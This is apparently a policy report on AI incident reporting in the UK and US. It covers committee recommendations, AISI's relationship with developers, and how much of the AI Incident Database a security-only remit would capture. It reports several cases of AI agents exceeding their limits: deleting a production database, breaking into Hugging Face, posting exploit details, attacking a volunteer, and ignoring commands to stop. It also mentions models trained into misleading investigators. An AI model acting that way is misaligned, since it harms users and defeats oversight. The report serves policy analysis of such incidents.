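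The Joint Committee on Human Rights had taken up bias two months earlier, in its September report. It gave examples that would not fit the business committee's list, such as systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause.

The government could therefore accept the business committee's case for incident reports and still do nothing to collect reports of bias. Neither committee intended this, but it could happen because agents that escape control look like a cyber security problem, and the government already has a cyber bill before Parliament.

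### The prime minister's four guardrails

The government normally has two months to respond to a Commons committee's report. By early December, the closest it had come to responding was on 30 November, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees. He proposed four "guardrails" for international agreement. One was that governments and the public should know about the risks of AI, with developers open about what they know and "quick to report incidents", according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The others concerned human control, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI a force for good.

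Byrne (2026) published a transcript of their exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Byrne said the principles echoed those in his committee's report, but he doubted that the companies would go along with them. He complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an outside evaluator published on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading companies and that some people there thought governments needed to intervene.

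Burnham wanted to pursue the guardrails through the G20, the group of large economies that the UK will chair in 2027. If countries agreed, developers might face similar expectations everywhere, which would ease the jurisdiction problem. But international agreements take time, and this one would have to include the United States and China to cover most of the leading developers.

The only compulsory reports in the announcement from Burnham's office were those under the cyber bill, which he promised to pass. The bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for breaking the rules. Burnham's office mentioned only attacks, but Narayan had said in March that the bill would also cover serious AI failures with no attacker. The final wording, and any guidance on it, will have to make clear whether such failures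 are covered.

The bill also leaves out government services, though the government said it would table an amendment committing it to review whether the new rules should cover them. Until that review leads to a change, a department might have no duty under the bill to report a failure of its own AI system to anyone. Tommy Shaffer Shane recommended in his 2024 paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience that the government start with these failures.

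| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What would be reported, and by whom | Recipient and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-sharing with AISI | In use; voluntary | Whatever developers choose to share | AISI; no deadline |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Serious attacks and other serious incidents, by essential services, data centres and managed IT providers | Their regulators; 24 hours for serious attacks |
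| October proposal | Under consideration, through the bill or related rules | Serious AI incidents and near-misses, probably by the same organisations | Undecided |
| Business committee's sixth gap | Recommended | Serious safety incidents, by AI developers | No recipient or deadline in the committee's summary |
| Prime minister's guardrail | Proposed for international agreement | Incidents, by AI developers | Governments and the public; "rapidly" |

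Burnham told the Liaison Committee that public and private organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. This shows that organisations will report AI incidents when there is a well-known place to send them, although a victim of an attack usually has less to hide than a developer whose own agent caused the damage.

### Should companies have to report to AISI?

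AISI is the natural body to analyse misalignment incidents because it tests the models involved and employs people who study how AI systems escape control. But requiring developers to report incidents to it would change its relationship with them, as they currently let it test unreleased models voluntarily.

Ministers have generally defended the voluntary arrangement. In October 2025, when an MP asked about mandatory testing before release, Narayan answered that AISI worked "in voluntary collaboration" with leading developers and had tested over 30 models. In May 2026, according to Westminster Brief, the minister described AISI as one of the only labs in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they released their models, including with Anthropic before it released Mythos. AISI later tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release too (Lloyd, 2026, *UK PM acknowledges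 AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). When Burnham set out his guardrails, he offered to support companies with AISI's expertise.

In these exchanges ministers did not argue that a duty to report would damage this cooperation, but it could. A developer can talk frankly to AISI partly because AISI can't punish it. If AISI's staff also received reports that could lead to a fine, the developer's lawyers might want to approve every conversation. The developer could also become less helpful without breaking any law. It could obey a narrow law on access by handing over the public version of its model, with its filters against hacking still on. AISI's staff had switched off the developers' filters in the July tests that went wrong. With the filters on, AISI would learn much less about what the model can do.

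Byrne's committee argues for putting the relationship on a legal footing, and some history supports it. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the science committee reported in 2024 that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the November 2023 summit. The MPs wanted the next government to name any company that had refused. So cooperation had already failed in some cases when companies had no legal duties to resent.

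Relying on goodwill also raises questions about AISI's independence. In her September letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, was taking a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". Clifford does not run AISI, but the case shows how close the government and the companies have become, which adds to the pressure on AISI not to embarrass developers and risk losing access to their models.

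A duty to report incidents could help companies that want to be open, because disclosure would put them at less of a disadvantage if every developer had to report. Anthropic's disclosures in October brought it trouble that a rival could have avoided by keeping quiet.

The committee has the better argument, provided that Parliament deals with reports and access together. The worst arrangement would be compulsory reports with voluntary access, because a developer that disliked AISI's questions about an incident could refuse it access to the next model. The committee identified both gaps and said that AISI's cooperation with companies "must be protected and strengthened", so it evidently thought AISI would still need their goodwill even with legal powers.

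AISI could keep that goodwill if another body received the reports, enforced the duty and passed the technical details to AISI. Shaffer Shane's 2024 proposal and Iqbal Mohamed's February amendment both kept the recipient separate from AISI. Developers might still worry about what AISI passes back, so the law would need to say whether a regulator could use the institute's analysis against them.

A separate recipient would also avoid AISI having to report its own incidents to itself, as it would if it were the official recipient. AISI was one of the three organisations whose incidents Narayan described to Parliament in September.

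## How many recorded incidents a security remit leaves out, and whether it should

Between February and July 2026, the AI Incident Database (AIID) added 257 incidents. A body that collected only cyber, chemical and biological misuse would have covered about 4% of them. Adding fraud and sexual imagery raises the share to 32%, and adding AI agents that act without instruction raises it to 36%. Even the widest of these remits leaves out almost two thirds of the incidents, including most bias and chatbot harm. A security body has good reasons to collect a narrow range of incidents, but most of them are also reasons for somebody else to collect the rest.

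### What the databases contain

AIID's incident numbering had reached 1697 by September 2026. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language model has sorted 1,600 AIID incidents by risk, cause and severity for MIT's AI Incident Tracker. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) gives the latest full breakdown, using the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026.

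| MIT domain | Incidents | Share of 1,498 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious actors | 567 | 38% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 314 | 21% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 243 | 16% |
| Misinformation | 196 | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 112 | 7% |
| Human-computer interaction | 42 | 3% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 24 | 2% |

These domains are too broad to match a remit, since "malicious actors" includes hackers, propagandists and people who fake celebrity endorsements. But they do give a minimum for how many incidents a security remit leaves out. A security body that took every incident in the first, second and fifth rows, including many failures unrelated to security, would cover 567 + 314 + 112 = 993 incidents and leave out 505, or 34%.

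A better estimate needs finer categories. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted AIID's 148 additions from May to July by theme, as he had the 109 from February to April. Many of these incidents happened earlier, some by years.

### The three sums

**Cyber, chemical and biological misuse.** Atherton put five of the February to April incidents under cybersecurity and malicious use. For May to July, he grouped hacking with AI agents, and six of the 11 incidents in that group involved an attacker, judging by their titles. The six include a ransomware operator, phishing sites built with Google's Gemini, and a Morse code message that tricked a trading bot into transferring $200,000. Adding them to the earlier five gives a total of 11 incidents, or 4.3% of 257. None of the cases he describes involved chemical or biological weapons.

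Six of the 11 are doubtful. In three, the attacker tricked an AI system instead of using one to attack something else. The other three are the phishing sites (which could count as fraud), a spam campaign, and Anthropic's accusation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. Without these six, the share falls to 2%.

Including crime adds 49 scams (22 in one batch and 27 in the other) and 23 cases of fake sexual images and related abuse (11 and 12). This raises the total from 11 to 83, or 32%.

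A remit limited to child sexual abuse material would not cover the many sexual images that show adults. At least nine of the 23 cases involve children or school students, and if only those nine count, the total is 69, or 27%. The MIT categories would be awkward for this purpose, because they put child sexual abuse material under "toxic content" but humiliating sexual imagery under "fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation".

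The 41 incidents of political misinformation and influence operations are a larger source of doubt. A security body could reasonably include the foreign campaigns among them. If it included all 41, its share of incidents would rise from 32% to 48%.

Including uninstructed actions by agents adds ten incidents, which raises the total from 83 to 93, or 36%. Seven are from February to April and involve agents or similar software. In one, an agent deleted a company's production database while working on a different task. In another, a coding agent published an attack on a volunteer who had closed its proposed change to some software. The three clear cases from May to July are OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a Claude model posting details of an exploit on public websites during a test, and an agent trying to delete a Meta researcher's emails despite her commands to stop.

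Some of the ten might not meet the US definition of a control incident, which requires an agent to take significant actions that breach its operator's limits. One agent only completed a task that a software project had set aside for a newcomer. Incidents involving self-driving cars, on the other hand, might qualify. A robotaxi that drives into floodwater is acting on its own, but it is failing at its task more than exceeding it. If all 25 incidents involving vehicles, robots and other physical systems counted, the share would be 46%.

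| Remit | February–April (109) | May–July (148) | Total (257) | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, chemical and biological misuse | 5 | 6 | 11 (4%) | 246 (96%) |
| Plus fraud and sexual imagery | 38 | 45 | 83 (32%) | 174 (68%) |
| Plus uninstructed actions by agents | 45 | 48 | 93 (36%) | 164 (64%) |

The 164 incidents outside the widest remit include 20 involving chatbots and 29 involving errors in court filings, news articles and other formal documents. These roundups have no separate group for bias, but in an earlier MIT classification of 988 incidents, published by the AI Incident Database, 115 (12%) were cases of unfair discrimination or misrepresentation.

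Neither institute's remit matches these rows exactly. CAISI's is closest to the first row plus the ten agent incidents, which comes to 21, or 8%. AISI works on the kinds of incident in all three rows and also studies emotional dependence on chatbots and political persuasion. If every chatbot and political incident counted, its research would be relevant to 93 + 20 + 41 = 154 incidents, or 60%, though it doesn't necessarily receive reports of them.

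### Do other records give the same answer?

The earlier MIT classification gives lower shares. Of its 988 incidents, 283 involved malicious actors. Of those, 193 were fraud and manipulation, 84 were disinformation and surveillance, and six were cyberattacks and weapons. Cyberattacks and weapons therefore make up 0.6% of all incidents, and including fraud and manipulation raises the count to 199, or 20%. Agents pursuing their own goals could add at most eight more, bringing it to 207, or 21%, unless the classifier put some agents under "lack of capability or robustness".

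The figure is lower partly because fraud has grown. In a later count of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors accounted for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025.

The OECD's monitor provides a check from a much larger set of news reports. The OECD says it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards around September 2026, but hazards include events that did no harm. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened these out and combined the rest with two other databases, including AIID. This left 9,001 incidents from 2016 to September 2026, of which 6,129 came from the OECD. Malicious misuse accounted for 43% and system failures for 13%, or 56% together. MIT's figures are 38% and 21%, a similar total of 59%.

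It is much less certain how many incidents the smallest remit, cyber and weapons misuse, would cover. In *RiskNet* (2026), another dataset built from news reports, cyberattacks and weapons make up 18% of incidents and fraud makes up 12%. Estimates for cyber and weapons misuse therefore range from under 1% to 18%, depending on the source. With fraud included, they range from 20% to 32%. It is fairly safe to conclude that a remit covering security and crime leaves out about two thirds of reported incidents or more.

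Starting from computer security records would give a very different answer. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combines 6,297 entries from software vulnerability databases with 342 from a database of AI harms. About 95% of that collection is about security, mostly because security engineers already recorded flaws routinely and had places to do so.

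### What the shares cannot show

Press coverage determines much of what gets into AIID and the OECD's monitor. Journalists favour stories that are new, emotional or clearly harmful, and *Scheming in the wild* (2026) cites this as one reason such databases probably miss technical cases of AI systems deceiving people. Slow harms are also hard to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event to record. The 20 chatbot incidents are therefore probably an undercount, perhaps a large one.

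Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Atherton became interested in fake videos around Kosovo's election and searched back through local news. As a result, 14 of the 25 political incidents from May to July are about Kosovo. He warns readers not to treat his groups as measures of how often harm occurs. Without those 14 incidents, the widest remit would cover 38% instead of 36%, so this search barely changes the result, but others could change it more.

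A count also gives every incident the same weight. The database has one entry for a system that skipped graduates' names at an Arizona college ceremony, and one for a web developer's suicide in Montreal after conversations with ChatGPT. The MIT AI Risk Initiative does rate severity, and found 29 incidents in 2024 with a high impact on national security, up from ten in 2023. Those numbers are small, but one successful attack with a biological weapon could do more harm than everything else in the database.

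For this comparison, the most serious gap is the detailed incident records that developers hold. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that databases like AIID contain only what somebody has published or submitted. Only 22 of the 988 incidents in the earlier MIT classification happened before release, whereas the summer's worst agent incidents happened during tests. Companies rarely report incidents to investors either. Allmendinger and colleagues found that companies that file reports with the US securities regulator had mentioned just 33 of the 1,901 incidents involving them (1.7%) in those filings.

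The count of ten agent incidents is therefore the least reliable number in the three sums. If just 40 more had become public and entered the database in the same six months, agent incidents would have replaced scams as the largest group.

### The case for a narrow intake

Few people can work out why an advanced model misbehaved, and a narrow intake would save their time for the cases that need them. On this argument, crime is an odd thing to include. Scams and sexual images make up 72 of the 93 incidents in the widest remit, and an investigator learns little about a model from another fake video of Elon Musk selling cryptocurrency. The police and the platforms that carry the adverts are better placed to deal with such crimes. With $10 million a year, CAISSI could perhaps study the other 21 incidents properly, but not all 257.

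Severity justifies a security remit better than the number of recorded incidents does. The first successful biological attack might be catastrophic, which is a reason to be ready to receive a report of a near-miss even if no attack has been recorded. *AIs’ threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes a mandatory reporting system for such threats, and compares the most advanced AI with nuclear power, aviation and dangerous research in the life sciences.

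These reports also need careful handling, because very few people should read the details if a model gave someone useful help with a pathogen. By contrast, publishing the details of a hiring tool that marked down older applicants could help other applicants find out whether the same had happened to them. One office could handle both kinds of report, but each kind would need its own staff, computer systems and secrecy rules, which would reduce the benefit of combining them.

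The last argument is about candour. The risk Hoefer describes, that others will use a frank report against the company, is greater for some incidents than others. An employer who reports that its hiring software discriminates may be admitting that it broke the law, whereas a developer whose agent escaped within its own network may not have broken any law. If both had to report to the same office, the developer's lawyers would probably treat every conversation with that office as one with a regulator.

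This is a strong argument for keeping the reports separate, but not for having no reports of discrimination, because people who suffer discrimination have rights whether or not their employer is willing to be frank.

### The case for a wider intake

The same defect in a model can cause several kinds of harm. AIID contains allegations that ChatGPT reinforced one man's stalking of women, reinforced another man's delusions before he attempted suicide, and discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before a blood clot reached his lungs. A tendency to agree with users might explain all three, though nobody has shown that it does. A body that collected only crime incidents would receive the stalking case and miss the others, so its staff would be less likely to look for a common cause. The same tendency could lead an agent to approve a dangerous command.

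A narrow intake also usually covers few companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) criticises New York's RAISE Act for this. The Act applies to models that took a great deal of money and computing power to train, but the paper argues that the risk depends more on how much an agent can do without supervision, which tools it has and where people use it.

Matias and Zhang's best example comes from June 2026, when researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it moves between devices. Developers can't monitor such models after release, so requiring them to report incidents would produce no report of such a worm. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies between the developer and the user. They also want reporting to be less burdensome,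 because the Act gives some companies a reason to avoid it.

This would cover many more incidents, but small companies might not be able to explain what went wrong. A clinic that uses an AI note-taker can report that the software invented a patient's drug habit, but it probably can't find out why. Its report would be useful mainly if someone could compare it with reports from other clinics using the same product.

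*The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that many recorded harms involve older, simpler AI systems built for a single purpose. A rule based on computing power would miss these harms. The Dutch childcare-benefit software is an example. Extending the rules to cheap AI agents would still leave such software out, so the case for collecting reports of bias applies to more systems than Matias and Zhang's criticism of the RAISE Act does.

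### GovAI's plan for frontier developers

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that reporting rules for companies building the most advanced models cover near-misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses.

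He also wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its operator, which Hugging Face could not do at first, and rules on which data developers must keep. Under his proposals, governments would test legal protections for companies that report early and frankly. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, someone would check that they had done so, and other companies would learn from it.

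These proposals would fix most of the reporting problems of summer 2026. OpenAI's warnings in May and June could have counted as near-misses, and independent investigators would not have had to accept OpenAI's time limit. Matias and Zhang raise another reason for independence, which is that training can give models an incentive to mislead investigators, and nobody has a reliable way to prevent it.

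But GovAI's plan is for frontier AI, and its leading examples are agents that broke into companies or tried to insert malicious code. It would not cover a biased hiring tool from a small software company or most companion apps. A chatbot from OpenAI or Google might come under some of the rules if a law counted serious harm to a user as an incident. The plan would greatly improve the collection of a narrow range of incidents, but it would not widen that range much.

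### Separate recipients, one format

A compromise would leave each kind of report with the body that knows the subject, but have every body record the same basic facts and pass cases on. Consumer and online safety regulators would take chatbot harm, equality and data protection bodies would take bias, and a security body would take agents and weapons. A shared form would record at least the product, the model and its version, what happened and who was harmed. With those details, the bodies could recognise the five rejections in the hiring example as one problem.

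Much of the work on a format is done, because the OECD already has a common framework for describing incidents. Perset and Aranda wrote its definitions so that countries could use the same terms while choosing which incidents to cover. The alternative is for each regulator to invent its own format. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) recommends that India add AI incidents to its telecoms rules because the country has no general AI law. That is sensible for India, but if every industry did this with different categories, nobody could combine the results.

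Parts of this system exist. The US guidance of October 2026 gives three agencies one definition, but only for AI agents that act without instruction. The FTC shares consumer complaints with law enforcement. The EU's AI Act comes closer because its definition of a serious incident covers harm to health, infrastructure and fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models report to the AI Office, while providers of high-risk systems report to market surveillance authorities. It is unclear whether any government has both a shared format and a routine way of passing on cases for all three kinds of harm.

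Passing cases on could also make companies less candid. If CAISI sent the FTC everything it learned about a chatbot, companies would be as guarded with CAISI as they are with the FTC. Removing the company's name, as NASA does with aviation reports, would work less well for AI because a few companies make most of the leading models, and a description of the failure may be enough to identify the company.

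Starting with referrals from regulators to the institutes, rather than the reverse, would be safer. Ofcom, the ICO, the FTC and the EEOC could send AISI or CAISI technical details of suspected model failures, with personal information removed. The institutes would look for common causes and leave enforcement to the regulators. Developers would have little new reason to withhold information from the institutes, because the regulator would already have the complaint. AISI could do this without taking bias back into its general remit, but it would need more staff and probably an instruction from ministers to assign them to this work.
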